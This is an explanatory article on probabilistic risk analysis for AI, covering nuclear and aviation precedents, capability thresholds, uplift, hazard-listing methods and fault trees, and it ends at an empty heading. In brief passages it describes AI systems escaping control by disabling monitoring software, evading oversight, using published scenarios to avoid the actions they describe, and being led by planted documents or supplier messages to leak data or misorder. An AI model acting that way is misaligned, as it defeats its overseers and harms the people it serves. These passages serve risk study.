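# Probabilistic risk scenario analysis for AI, and how regulators could require it

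## What probabilistic risk scenario analysis is and where it came from

Probabilistic risk scenario analysis is a method for estimating how a technology might cause harm, and how much. An analyst lists risk scenarios, which are chains of events leading from a source of danger to a specific harm. The analyst then breaks each chain into steps and estimates how likely the whole chain is and how severe the result would be, in deaths, money or another unit. The method descends from probabilistic risk assessment, an engineering practice that American nuclear regulators developed in the 1970s to list accident scenarios and estimate the frequency and severity of each. Researchers are now adapting it to advanced AI, where the accident record is short and the worst scenarios have never happened.

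### Risk as an answer to three questions

Engineers usually take their definition of risk from two nuclear-risk consultants, Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. A risk analysis, on their account, answers three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? And if it does happen, how bad would it be? Each scenario on the list gets three entries: a description *s*, a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*. The risk is the whole set of these triplets:

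R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

Kaplan and Garrick distinguished risk from hazard, which is only a source of possible harm. The ocean, for example, is a hazard. Crossing it in a rowboat is very risky, but a large liner is a safeguard that makes the crossing much less so. Adding safeguards reduces the risk but never brings it to zero.

They also distinguished probability from frequency, which is the result of repeated trials, such as the share of pumps that fail in a year. They used "probability" to mean a degree of belief, which can apply even to events that have happened once or never. They defined the scale with a lottery. If a basket holds coupons numbered 1 to 1,000, a probability of 0.632 is the confidence a person should have of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower.

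A small invented example shows how the answers combine. Suppose criminals attempt a certain fraud against a country's banks 200 times a year, each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and each success costs $1 million. Multiplying frequency, chance of success and severity gives the expected yearly loss:

200 × 0.05 × $1 million = $10 million

Now take an attack on the payment network that all the banks share. Someone tries it about once in ten years, the attempt has a 1% chance of success, and a success would cost $10 billion:

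0.1 × 0.01 × $10 billion = $10 million

The expected losses are identical, but the losses are distributed very differently. If the fraud attempts succeed or fail independently, they cost between $4 million and $16 million in about nineteen years out of twenty, and the banks can budget for that. The network attack costs nothing in 999 years out of 1,000 and $10 billion in the remaining one. The chance of losing more than $1 billion next year is practically zero for the fraud and one in a thousand for the network attack.

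This is why Kaplan and Garrick disliked the common formula that risk is probability times consequence, and preferred to say probability *and* consequence. To keep the rare, very large losses in view (statisticians call them the tail), they sorted the scenarios by damage and added up the probabilities, starting with the most damaging. For any level of damage, the resulting risk curve gives the probability of suffering at least that much. Because the analyst is also unsure of the probabilities, they thought a full answer required a family of curves.

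Many organisations only assess risk qualitatively. Paté-Cornell (2025) points out in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* that these assessments describe a risk in words, such as "small" or bigger than some other risk. Such descriptions are quick to produce and hard to dispute, but nobody can add them up or check them against a numerical limit.

One objection to the three questions, which critics raised against the first big reactor study, is that the list of possible accidents is infinite and any analysis is finite, so the analysis may leave out the dangerous scenario. Kaplan and Garrick agreed, and added a final category to the table called "other", with its own probability. One piece of evidence about that category is that none of its scenarios has happened yet, since any that had would already be on the list. The strength of this evidence depends on how long people have been watching the technology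 and whether it has stayed the same in that time. Kaplan and Garrick also noted that the objection is not enough on its own to decide against building something, because an analysis of the alternatives would be incomplete too.

Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni (2026), in *Beyond the Triplet*, make a different criticism, using AI as their example. They agree that a single risk value hides the difference between frequent small harms and rare large ones, but they think the triplet is also too narrow. It assumes that analysts can list and measure the consequences, and it leaves out much of what people care about, such as whether those exposed had any say. They add that calling a danger a "risk" can lead to a long analysis while the danger remains. Kaplan and Garrick's definition can meet some of these objections, since it allows for several kinds of damage side by side. But it has no place for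 consent and fairness, so a regulator would have to weigh them separately.

### How nuclear regulators came to use probabilities

The history matters for AI because nuclear regulators also began their work before the accident they feared had ever happened. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated American nuclear power, at first relied on what engineers call deterministic safety. Designers picked a set of credible accidents, built in generous margins against them and added several layers of defence, ending with the containment building around the reactor.

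Early attempts to estimate the risk of a major reactor accident went badly, according to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), written by the official historian of the agency that later took over from the AEC. In a 1957 government study, the worst accident killed 3,400 people and destroyed property worth $7 billion. The AEC polled experts on how likely such an accident was and settled on roughly one in a million per reactor per year, while admitting that no one would ever know the exact figure. In the mid-1960s, a contractor with little operating data could say only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation, which would allow two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. A second estimate, which combined judgment with failure data, ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 quadrillion, and AEC staff judged the estimates useless.

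In 1966, experts reviewing plans for two large new reactors realised that a melting core might have enough energy to burn through the reactor vessel and breach the containment building. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later recalled that until then the nuclear establishment had counted on containment to hold in every case, and so assumed that even the worst accident would have zero consequence. After the discovery, it had to argue that a severe accident was possible but very improbable, which raised the question of how improbable.

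Experts distrusted the industry's first estimates. General Electric put the probability that a reactor would fail to shut down after a routine disturbance at less than one in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, called the figure "nonsense", and experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put the probability between one in 100 and one in 10,000. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety committee, estimated that shutdown systems failed about once in every thousand times they were needed. His estimate allowed for common-cause failures, in which a single condition disables several safeguards at once. A defect of this kind had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

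In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the probabilities and consequences of accidents together. Hanauer had doubts: "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Over three years, and for roughly $4 million, Rasmussen's team of about 60 people traced thousands of accident paths with event trees and fault trees, two kinds of branching diagram, using failure rates for pumps, valves and human operators. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which replaced the AEC as regulator in January 1975, published the report that October as the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known by its document number, WASH-1400.

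The AEC had expected Rasmussen to confirm that a meltdown was a one-in-a-million event. His team estimated the chance at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, some fifty times higher, or one in 200 each year for a fleet of 100 reactors. They also concluded that most meltdowns would do far less harm than people feared. Regulators had concentrated on a sudden break in a large cooling pipe, but the team found that small leaks, human error and common-cause failures contributed more to the risk.

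The report's executive summary compared its numbers with everyday dangers and concluded that the risk was comparatively small. It stated that, with 100 reactors operating, an accident that killed 1,000 people was as likely as a meteor killing that many by striking an American population centre. Critics objected that the summary compared well-measured risks, such as air crashes, with very uncertain ones. After complaints from Congress, the NRC appointed a review panel in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis. The panel found optimistic assumptions about evacuation, a doubtful weather model, and poor treatment of earthquakes, fires and human error, according to *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016). It could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it was sure that the stated margins of error were much too narrow, partly because Rasmussen's team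 had no good way to quantify common causes of failure.

The NRC accepted these findings in a January 1979 policy statement, which a staff lawyer forwarded to a licensing board that March (Lewis, 1979; not the panel's chairman). The commissioners withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and said they did not regard the overall risk figure as reliable. But they also supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment in regulation and told their staff to keep using the parts of the study that were backed by adequate data.

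Two months after that decision, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve had stuck open, coolant drained away slowly, and operators misread their instruments and turned off pumps they needed. Rasmussen's team had singled out small leaks and operator error, although they had not described that exact sequence and had studied a pressurised-water reactor of a different make. Their ranking of scenarios restored the method's reputation. The disputed total contributed little to that recovery, although Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis panel, judged in 2015 that the frequencies had been "more or less right" as well.

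The method returned gradually. By 1982 the NRC's chairman considered it important for licensing, designing new reactors and setting research priorities, according to *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history on the NRC's website. The agency published a new study of five plants in 1990, and in 1995 it adopted a policy of using the method in all regulatory matters as far as methods and data allow. The policy kept the older deterministic rules and added probabilities to them. In March 2026 the NRC finalised an optional set of licensing rules for new reactors, as Nuclear News reported in *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). Probabilistic risk assessment has a prominent role under those rules, according to the NRC's *Part 53* page, but applicants may use other systematic evaluations of risk instead.

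### Aviation's one-in-a-billion limit

Aircraft regulators went further and set a numerical working limit for one class of failure. In large aircraft, a catastrophic failure condition should occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

The International Federation of Airworthiness, an industry safety body, reconstructs the reasoning behind the one-in-a-billion limit, starting from the historical accident rate. If a tenth of accidents came from aircraft systems, such as controls or electrics, those systems caused about four accidents per 10 million flight hours. Regulators wanted to reduce that to fewer than one. They then guessed that a large aircraft has about 100 separate failure conditions that could kill, and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave each a limit of one in a billion flight hours.

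American law states the requirement in words. FAA's *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024), a Federal Aviation Administration rule, defines an "extremely improbable" failure as one that nobody expects to occur during the entire operational life of all aircraft of a given type. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guidance document that manufacturers are free not to follow, describes the methods for showing that a failure meets this definition. The FAA exempts some equipment from the analysis, including emergency slides and cabin lighting for evacuations. These must meet specific design or reliability requirements instead, because evacuations happen in too many different ways for anyone to determine the probability. No single failure may bring the aircraft down, however improbable the analysis shows it to be.

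This mixture seems to be normal. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compared the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, financial and submarine sectors and found that all five combine fixed guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilistic estimates of everything else.

### What AI developers measure instead

Most leading AI developers have built their safety policies around capability thresholds, which are levels of measured model ability at which the developer must add safeguards. The developer tests a new model on tasks related to some danger, and if the results reach the threshold, it must tighten security, restrict what the model will answer, or delay release. OpenAI, for example, has set one threshold at the point where a model could give novices meaningfully more help in creating known biological or chemical threats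 than the tools available in 2021.

Capability testing is practical because a developer can run the tests before release, and nobody has to agree on the probability of an event that has never happened. But a test score only describes a hazard. Touzet and colleagues say that capabilities are sources of risk, not risks themselves, and that capability scores should be among the inputs to a risk model. Developers who use only the scores have no estimate of likelihood or harm on which to base a decision.

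In the fraud example, suppose a new model solves 80% of the tasks in a fraud-related test, where its predecessor solved 50%. If the banks confirm every large transfer by telephone, the criminals' success rate may stay at 5% and the expected loss at $10 million. Without that check, the rate might rise to 8% and the loss to $16 million, even though the model's test score is the same. To estimate the loss from the score, an analyst needs to know how many criminals would use the model, how well their targets defend themselves, which steps of the crime the test covers, and what each success costs. Touzet and colleagues list similar omissions, including the behaviour of attackers and the path from capability to harm, and note that a single benchmark often measures several abilities at once.

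Safeguards raise the same difficulty. A developer whose model crosses a threshold adds safeguards, but the threshold doesn't define how much harm is acceptable once they are in place, so whether they are sufficient remains a matter of opinion. Defining that level would require a risk threshold, which is a limit on the probability of a given harm, and someone would have to estimate that probability.

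### Baseline risk and uplift

Fraud existed before AI, so analysts do not attribute the full loss to a model. They estimate the baseline risk, which is the risk if AI did not exist or gave no meaningful help, and the uplift, which is the increase over that baseline due to AI.

In the example the baseline is $10 million a year. Suppose that AI raises the number of attempts from 200 to 300, because more people can now manage the fraud, and raises the chance of success from 5% to 8%:

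300 × 0.08 × $1 million = $24 million

The uplift is $14 million. The extra attempts alone would have added $5 million and the better success rate alone $6 million; the remaining $3 million arises because the two changes multiply. Splitting the uplift this way helps in choosing safeguards, since keeping novices away from the model reduces the number of attempts, while better checks at the banks reduce the success rate. Safeguards on the model can at most remove the uplift, bringing the loss back down to $10 million. Uplift can also be negative, if the banks gain more from AI than the criminals do.

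The choice of baseline affects the result of the analysis. Once criminals use AI routinely, current crime figures already include some uplift, and an analyst has to estimate what the figures would be without AI. Comparing each new model with the tools already on the market avoids that work, but ten models in a row could each add a little risk, each pass as a minor change, and together double the risk. A fixed reference year, such as OpenAI's 2021, prevents this drift, but the comparison becomes more hypothetical every year.

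The comparison has no obvious starting point for loss-of-control scenarios, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. These scenarios cannot happen without AI, so the baseline is zero and the uplift is the entire risk. This is correct but does not help the analyst estimate that risk. An analyst estimating fraud can start from police records and bank losses and then ask experts how much AI would change them, but loss of control has no earlier human version whose frequency anyone could look up. Comparing a new system with those already in use does not help much either, because the analyst would first need to know how likely the existing systems are to escape control, which raises the same problem.

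## Listing the ways AI could cause harm

Analysts can estimate the probability of a risk scenario only after someone has thought of it. They have little to draw on when listing scenarios for most of the worst outcomes that people fear from AI. According to Touzet and colleagues, the published lists are still patchy. Most cover a single domain, such as cyberattacks or biological threats, and few trace every step from hazard to harm.

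To compare the methods, suppose a supermarket chain lets an AI assistant order fresh food for its 400 shops. The assistant reads suppliers' messages, predicts sales and places the orders, and a stock manager can cancel any order.

### Taxonomies, past incidents and parts

The quickest way to start a list is to borrow a taxonomy, a ready-made classification of hazards. In computer security, for example, analysts can use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Someone assessing the ordering assistant would go through the headings one by one, and under "privacy" might realise that the suppliers' messages contain confidential prices. An empty heading shows where nobody has looked yet. But nothing in the taxonomy points to a harm that fits none of its headings, and Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) caution in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that assessors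 can become anchored to the categories and examples in front of them.

Incident databases have the advantage of recording real events, but they omit harms that haven't happened yet. Relying on them invites what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, treating the worst event on record as the worst possible. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) worry about this habit particularly in AI, since new systems may open routes to harm that nobody has imagined.

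Engineers often work from a machine's parts, as in failure mode and effects analysis, which lists every component, the ways it can fail, and how each failure would affect the rest. This suits a pump or a power grid. A neural network does not divide into components with known failure rates, as Wisakanto and colleagues point out, so an analyst has to list the system's abilities and permissions instead. For the ordering assistant, those would include reading messages, forecasting sales and spending money. In any system, working from parts can also miss accidents that happen while every part works as designed.

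### STPA and accidents in which nothing breaks

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding accidents of this kind. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the system states that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, which shows who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. For each command, they work out what would be unsafe, such as giving it too late or not at all, and look for reasons that might happen.

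In the supermarket, one of the commands the stock manager can give is to cancel an order. Suppose a fruit supplier switches from selling single items to selling crates of 25, and the assistant misses the change and orders 25 times too much. The manager sees the figures the next morning, as usual, and cancels at once, but the lorries have already left. A list of parts and their failures would probably include the assistant's mistake. It would be less likely to include the delay, because the manager was alert, the report arrived on time, and the company had designed the process so that orders leave before anyone sees them.

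Researchers have begun to apply STPA to the most advanced AI systems. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies it to a published safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, and concludes that STPA can find causes of harm that a less structured analysis may miss. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) studies an imaginary AI company that uses an AI agent to write its own code. The company is based on public documents and has the safeguards that real developers describe. The controllers in its control structure are the safety team, the software engineers, and the agent itself. In one of the unsafe commands the study identifies, which resembles the supermarket's, the safety team is too late in ordering the agent to stop, either because the approval procedure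 is slow or because the warning reached the team late.

They also used a related method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), to look for problems that build up through ordinary work. In their model, a single set of company policies governs the engineers, the agent, the code reviews and the monitoring. Over several months, people under pressure to work faster might make small exceptions to all of these policies, each sensible on its own. The safeguards would then weaken together, making the pressure a common cause even though no safeguard had failed. For a third method, they read developers' published safety policies for gaps. They found a named role with authority to widen a model's use, but no equivalent role with authority to narrow it. Carlucci and colleagues stress that developers may have a role with authority to narrow use without disclosing it.

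These findings are about how an organisation is arranged, so testing the model alone would not have produced them. They are also only candidate problems, because Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data to check whether any occur in practice. They say that other analysts could reasonably have drawn a different control structure and found different dangers. They used language models to suggest some of the scenarios, and rejected one pattern because it was unrealistic given the safeguards. FRAM assumes that everyone involved is doing their best, so it does not cover an AI system that deliberately evades oversight. The analysis is limited to the company, so it includes harm to the rest of society only as a consequence of what happens within the company. Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank their findings by likelihood or severity, since numbers based on public documents would seem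 more reliable than they were.

### From a list to a score

Wisakanto and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment went further and built a framework for listing and scoring scenarios. They call it PRA for AI, after probabilistic risk assessment. They chose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Other researchers have chosen depth, as in a study that covers nine scenarios of AI-assisted cyberattacks in detail.

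An assessment starts from four categories of "aspects". Capabilities are what the system can do, and domain knowledge is the information it has about risky subjects. Affordances are its surroundings and permissions, such as internet access. Impact domains are the parts of the world that could be harmed, from a person's health to an ecosystem. Each category divides into groups, then individual aspects, then particular hazards. The hazards in the published taxonomy are examples, and assessors add their own.

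For each aspect, the assessors imagine it at the highest level that is plausible for the system, while everything else stays the same. For example, they ask what could go wrong if the ordering assistant had much greater freedom to spend. They consider harm from incompetence, such as misreading a crate as a single item, separately from harm from competence. A very competent assistant might forecast a storm so well that it buys all the bread in the region and leaves smaller shops with none. In more thorough assessments, they also look at aspects in pairs. An assistant that can both read outside messages and spend money could fall for a message that a dishonest supplier wrote to influence its orders.

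The assessors then trace each scenario from the system to society. They can work forwards from an ability or backwards from a harm, and the finished pathway has six elements. For the fruit order, these might be:

1. *Source aspect*, the property of the system where the chain starts: the assistant can operate the ordering software by itself.
2. *First hazard*: it misreads the change from single items to crates.
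3. *Intermediate steps*: the company's automatic check lets the order through, and the manager cancels too late.
4. *Propagation operator*, the way in which the harm spreads or grows: the same assistant makes the same mistake for all 400 shops on the same night. The framework's term for this is correlation.
5. *Last hazard*: the shops receive far more fruit than they can sell.
6. *Terminal aspect*, the part of the world that suffers: the use and distribution of resources.

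If a shop normally orders $2,000 of fruit a day, the mistake costs 400 × 25 × $2,000 = $20 million, assuming all the fruit goes to waste. The assessors look up this loss in a table of severity levels, which also covers lost jobs, environmental damage, social disruption and international conflict.

| Severity level | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1, marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million |
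| 2, tragic | 20 | $200 million |
| 3, severe | 700 | $7 billion |
| 4, devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion |
| 5, extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion |
| 6, globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion |

The fruit order is at level 1. The thresholds for deaths come from multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers and rounding the results: 21, then 21 × 34 = 714, then 714 × 55 = 39,270, and so on. Each level covers a wider range than the one below, to reflect how harm from AI could cascade from a local incident to a global one. The $40 billion at level 4 looks like a misprint for $400 billion, because levels 1, 2, 3 and 5 all equate one death with $10 million.

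Next comes likelihood, over a period that the assessors fix in advance. Suppose that in any one year there is a 20% chance that a supplier makes such a change and the assistant misreads it. If that happens, the automatic check has a 10% chance of missing the error, and if the check misses it, there is a 25% chance that the manager cancels too late:

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.005, or 1 in 200

The framework has nine likelihood levels, numbered 0 to 8. Level 8 covers anything likelier than 1 in 10, and each level below it is ten times less likely. The fruit order has a likelihood of 1 in 200, which puts it in level 6 (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100). A final table combines severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9, where this scenario scores 3. Without the automatic check, the likelihood would rise to 1 in 20 and the risk level to 4.

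Wide levels suit rough estimates, since the true chance could be five times lower, or nearly twice as high, without changing the result. But the scale has no level for chances between 1 in 100 million, where level 1 stops, and 1 in a trillion, where level 0 begins. An assessor who thinks a globally catastrophic scenario has a 1 in a billion chance has to choose between a risk level of 6 and a risk level of 0.

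If team members disagree about an estimate, they compare their reasons and adopt the highest estimate that still seems justified. The framework then gives each group of aspects the risk level of its worst scenario. This prevents a long list of trivial scenarios from diluting a serious one, but a system with fifty scenarios at level 5 gets the same headline result as a system with one. Readers can see the difference only in a second table, which counts the scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood.

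There is still little evidence that the framework works. When Wisakanto and colleagues published it, the tool was an early spreadsheet that users had just begun to test. They reported favourable comments from risk experts and planned to publish case studies. In their short illustration, someone plants a misleading document in the files an AI system consults, which later causes the system to forward confidential data. They did not test whether separate teams assessing the same system would produce similar lists or scores, which might be the most useful thing for a regulator to know.

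### Dark speculation

Invented stories can help analysts find harms that appear in neither the record of past incidents nor the taxonomy. War games can too, because a player trying to win may make a move that no planner had considered. But writers tend to choose events that are dramatic or that resemble something they already know. Carpenter and colleagues propose "dark speculation", which pairs the stories with underwriting, the process insurers use to estimate how often a loss will occur and how large it will be.

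One model divides catastrophic events into three classes. *Observed* events have happened. *Imagined* events have not, but somebody has described them in enough detail for others to estimate the losses. The rest are *unimagined*, and are labelled *solus Deus scit*, "God alone knows". Events can move only towards the observed class, because the model assumes that nobody forgets a story once it is on record. Every possible event would eventually happen, but waiting for them all would take a long time and bring very large losses.

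In each round, an agency describes one hypothetical catastrophe in detail, and a separate group of underwriters estimates its probability and losses. The agency adds these estimates to those for observed events and publishes the result. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism when the government sends them a hypothetical attack and asks what it would cost them.

Carpenter and colleagues describe the losses with a compound Poisson process, a standard model in insurance:

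X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

- X(t) is the total loss up to time *t*.
- N(t) is the number of catastrophes up to time *t*. They arrive at random, at an average rate of λ (lambda) a year. The process has no memory, so ten quiet years make the next year neither safer nor more dangerous.
- Z₁, Z₂ and so on are the losses from each catastrophe. They are independent of one another and of the number of catastrophes, with an average of ξ (xi) and a standard deviation of σ (sigma).

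The expected loss over *t* years is λξt, and the variance, which measures how widely the total loss can vary, is λt(σ² + ξ²). The full model also includes small, continuous losses, but the paper omits them to focus on catastrophes.

Suppose the supermarket's records show one minor ordering error every five years, each costing $2 million. The expected loss is 0.2 × $2 million = $400,000 a year. The fruit order has never happened, but after considering a story about it, the underwriters estimate a rate of 0.005 a year and a loss of $20 million, which adds $100,000 a year to the expected loss. If every error of a given kind costs the same amount, including the imagined event raises the expected loss by a quarter and multiplies the variance by three and a half. An analyst who relies on history alone would underestimate the average loss somewhat, and the danger of a very bad year much more.

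That analyst might still have allowed for part of the imagined risk through casual reflection. If π (pi) stands for the share they would have allowed for, their estimate falls short of the combined one by

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

for each imagined risk. With π at 0.3, the shortfall for the supermarket is $70,000 a year. Carpenter and colleagues prove that the gap is largest in the early rounds and when the analyst is slow to learn.

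They call this shortfall a bias, but they measure it against the underwriters' estimate, which may be wrong. Suppose the fruit order would really happen once in 2,000 years. The true expected loss is then $410,000 a year. The analyst without the story, at $430,000, is off by $20,000, while the agency, at $500,000, is off by $90,000. The proof assumes this cannot happen. In the model, errors in the estimated losses average out to zero, and an analyst without stories can never estimate imagined events better than the underwriters do. The scenarios also must not overlap, or adding them up would count the same loss twice. Real catastrophes may also come in clusters, for example after attackers discover a new weakness, although the authors think they could adapt the model for that. So the mathematics shows how much speculation can add if the underwriters are roughly right. The authors say the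 best way to find out whether underwriters would be right about AI is to try it.

This makes the underwriters' independence important. Carpenter and colleagues consider a regulator who would ban or delay a system once the estimated loss passed a certain limit. If the people who wrote the stories also supplied the probabilities, one terrifying story could push the estimate over that limit, particularly in an early round with few other stories to average it against. Separate underwriters can take the story as written and still conclude that it will almost never happen. This helps only if they get better at discounting stories as the stories become more extreme, which Carpenter and colleagues assume but do not demonstrate. They also admit that if the underwriters are as frightened as the writers, an analyst who never heard the story may do better. Formally separating the two groups would achieve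 little if both came from the same small community and shared its fears.

Detailed scenarios are also hard to assign probabilities to. Underwriters need the detail to estimate losses, but a catastrophe specified down to the date and street corner will almost certainly never happen exactly as described. They have to decide which wider class of events the scenario represents, and the probability depends heavily on that choice. Carpenter and colleagues ask which details matter for the estimate but do not answer the question.

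Publishing the stories could help governments and companies prepare, but criminals could learn from them too. An AI system working against its overseers might also use the stories to avoid the actions they describe and choose another. One proposal is to keep some stories private, although that would make it harder for analysts to learn from each other.

### The scenarios nobody listed

However analysts build their list, they can add up only the risks that someone has observed or imagined, so their total leaves out any that nobody has imagined. This is the completeness problem. Even if every estimate on the list is correct, the total is too low by an unknown amount. If some estimates are too high, the total may be too high as well, so it is not a safe minimum. Carpenter and colleagues warn that people who have worked through many scenarios may become overconfident about what remains, which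 could make the problem worse.

Analysts can get some idea of the size of Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category by having two teams build lists separately. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second. If one team lists 40 scenarios, the other lists 30, and 20 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. The teams have found 50 between them, so about ten are missing. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the obvious scenarios and miss the strange ones. The calculation also doesn't measure how severe the missing scenarios are. But if two careful teams' lists hardly overlap, neither list is close to complete.

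Using several methods helps for the same reason. Carlucci and colleagues got different findings from each of their three methods, so a team that has only used a taxonomy could try STPA or a war game next. After each incident or near miss, analysts can check whether it was on the list. If several were missing, that would be a reason to increase the allowance for "other". A major update to a model is also a reason to review the list, since the old one describes the previous version. Analysts who drop scenarios to save work should record the probability they dropped, or the total left out will grow without anyone noticing.

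A list can be useful without containing the exact sequence of events. Rasmussen's team had pointed to the right kinds of failure before Three Mile Island without describing that accident. Broad classes of events leave fewer gaps than detailed stories do. Working backwards from the harm leaves fewer still, because there are far fewer kinds of harm than causes. The supermarket could estimate how often it will waste more than $10 million of food in a year for any reason, and this figure would include causes that nobody has thought of. The estimate would be crude, though, and for harms that have never happened there would be no past record to base it on.

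Some safeguards also work whatever the cause. If the supermarket caps the assistant's spending at twice the normal daily amount, the cap will stop the fruit order and any other mistake that makes the assistant order far too much. But, as with the containment building around a reactor, analysts still have to look for scenarios that would defeat the safeguard, such as one where the assistant has permission to change its own spending limit.

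## Breaking a scenario into steps and combining their probabilities

Analysts break a scenario that has never happened into steps because some of the steps may have a track record. For example, no one has data on how often an AI assistant orders 25 times too much fruit, but a supermarket can look up how often its automatic checks miss an error and how quickly its managers cancel orders. The arithmetic for combining the steps is simple. Most of the difficulty is in working out how the steps affect one another, which engineers do by drawing diagrams.

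### Fault trees, event trees and bowties

A fault tree starts from a harm, which engineers call the top event, and works back to its causes. Suppose the top event is that a dishonest supplier tricks the supermarket into overpaying. The analyst finds two routes. In route A, the supplier sends the ordering assistant a misleading message, and in route B, it sends the accounts department a false invoice. Either route is enough to cause the overpayment, so an OR gate connects them to the top event. Each route requires several things to go wrong, so an AND gate connects those things within the route.

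The University of Nottingham's *Fault Tree Analysis*, a set of lecture slides, uses the term "minimal cut set" for a list of failures that is just enough to cause the top event. This tree has two, one for each route. Analysts look first for cut sets with a single member, because then one failure is enough to cause the harm.

An event tree starts from a first failure and branches forward. For the fruit order, the first failure is the assistant's misreading of the supplier's change, with its 20% chance each year. The tree then branches at the automatic check and again at the manager, which gives three endings:

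- The check stops the order: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18
- The manager cancels in time: 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.015
- The fruit arrives: 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.005

The probabilities of the endings add up to the original 0.2, and each ending can have its own level of harm. Event trees suit scenarios where the order of events matters and one starting event can lead to several outcomes. Fault trees are better when the harm is clear but its causes are unclear.

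A bowtie diagram joins a fault tree on the left to an event tree on the right. They meet at one event in the middle, such as an AI company losing control of a system. Barriers on the left are meant to prevent that event, and barriers on the right are meant to limit the damage afterwards. The diagram works badly when the damage depends heavily on what caused the event. For example, the system might have escaped by disabling the monitoring software, which may also be one of the barriers on the right.

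### Multiplying steps and adding routes

For steps that must all happen, the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

where the vertical bar means "given that". The second probability is the chance of B in a world where A has already happened, and the third assumes both A and B. This rule always holds. If the steps are independent, so that one tells you nothing about the next, the analyst can multiply their ordinary probabilities.

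For independent alternative routes, it is easiest to calculate the chance that every route fails and subtract it from 1:

P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

In the supermarket's route A, the message has a 0.5 chance of getting past the spam filter, the assistant then has a 0.2 chance of acting on it, and the manager has a 0.1 chance of missing the inflated order. In route B, the invoice has a 0.3 chance of resembling one the company expects, a clerk has a 0.1 chance of approving it, and an auditor has a 0.1 chance of missing it.

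Route A: 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01

Route B: 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.003

If the supplier tries both routes independently, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (0.99 × 0.997) = 0.01297, or about 0.013

With 20 independent attempts a year, each using both routes, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.98703²⁰ = 0.23, or 23%

Adding the 20 probabilities would give 26%, which is close to the right answer. With 100 attempts, the sum would be an impossible 130%, while the right answer is 73%. The sum is still needed to calculate the expected loss, because it gives the average number of successes per year, which is 0.26 for 20 attempts.

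The 23% also depends on the attempts being independent. If they are, Route A alone has an 18% chance of working at least once in 20 attempts. But the manager's 10% may instead be the chance that the company has hired someone who never checks. The average number of successes would still be 0.2 a year, but the chance of at least one would fall to 9%, and years with any successes would average 2.3. AI systems can fail in this way because thousands of copies of one model share the same weaknesses, so a trick that fools one copy will often fool the rest.

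### Common causes and Bayesian networks

Dependence between safeguards is more dangerous, because it can make the harm itself much likelier. Take three safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If they are independent, they all fail together 0.1% of the time:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Now suppose that all three run on the same language model, and that 1% of the time something in the input confuses that model and disables them all. The chance that all three fail becomes

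0.01 + (0.99 × 0.001) = 0.011, or about 1.1%

The 1.1% chance that all three safeguards fail together is eleven times the 0.1% expected if they failed independently. Testing them one at a time would hardly reveal the problem, since each would fail 10.9% of the time instead of 10%. Adding a fourth safeguard on the same model would only reduce the chance of all of them failing from 1.1% to 1.0%, while halving the chance of the shared failure would reduce it to 0.6%.

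A Bayesian network is a diagram that can represent such connections. Each circle is an uncertain fact, and an arrow from one circle to another means that the second depends on the first. Here, an arrow would run from the shared model to each safeguard. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation SaferAI describe this use of Bayesian networks in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. A later section covers SaferAI's models of AI-assisted cyberattacks.

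Analysts can also use a network to revise estimates when evidence comes in. If two of the three safeguards have just failed, the chance that the shared model is at fault rises from 1% to 50%, and the chance that the third safeguard fails too rises from 11% to 55%. An analyst who assumed the safeguards were independent would still estimate 10%. The drawback is that a network needs many estimates. A step that depends on three yes-or-no facts needs eight separate probabilities, one for each combination, and for AI there may be no data for any of them. An event tree is enough for a short chain with no shared causes.

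### Carrying uncertainty through the tree

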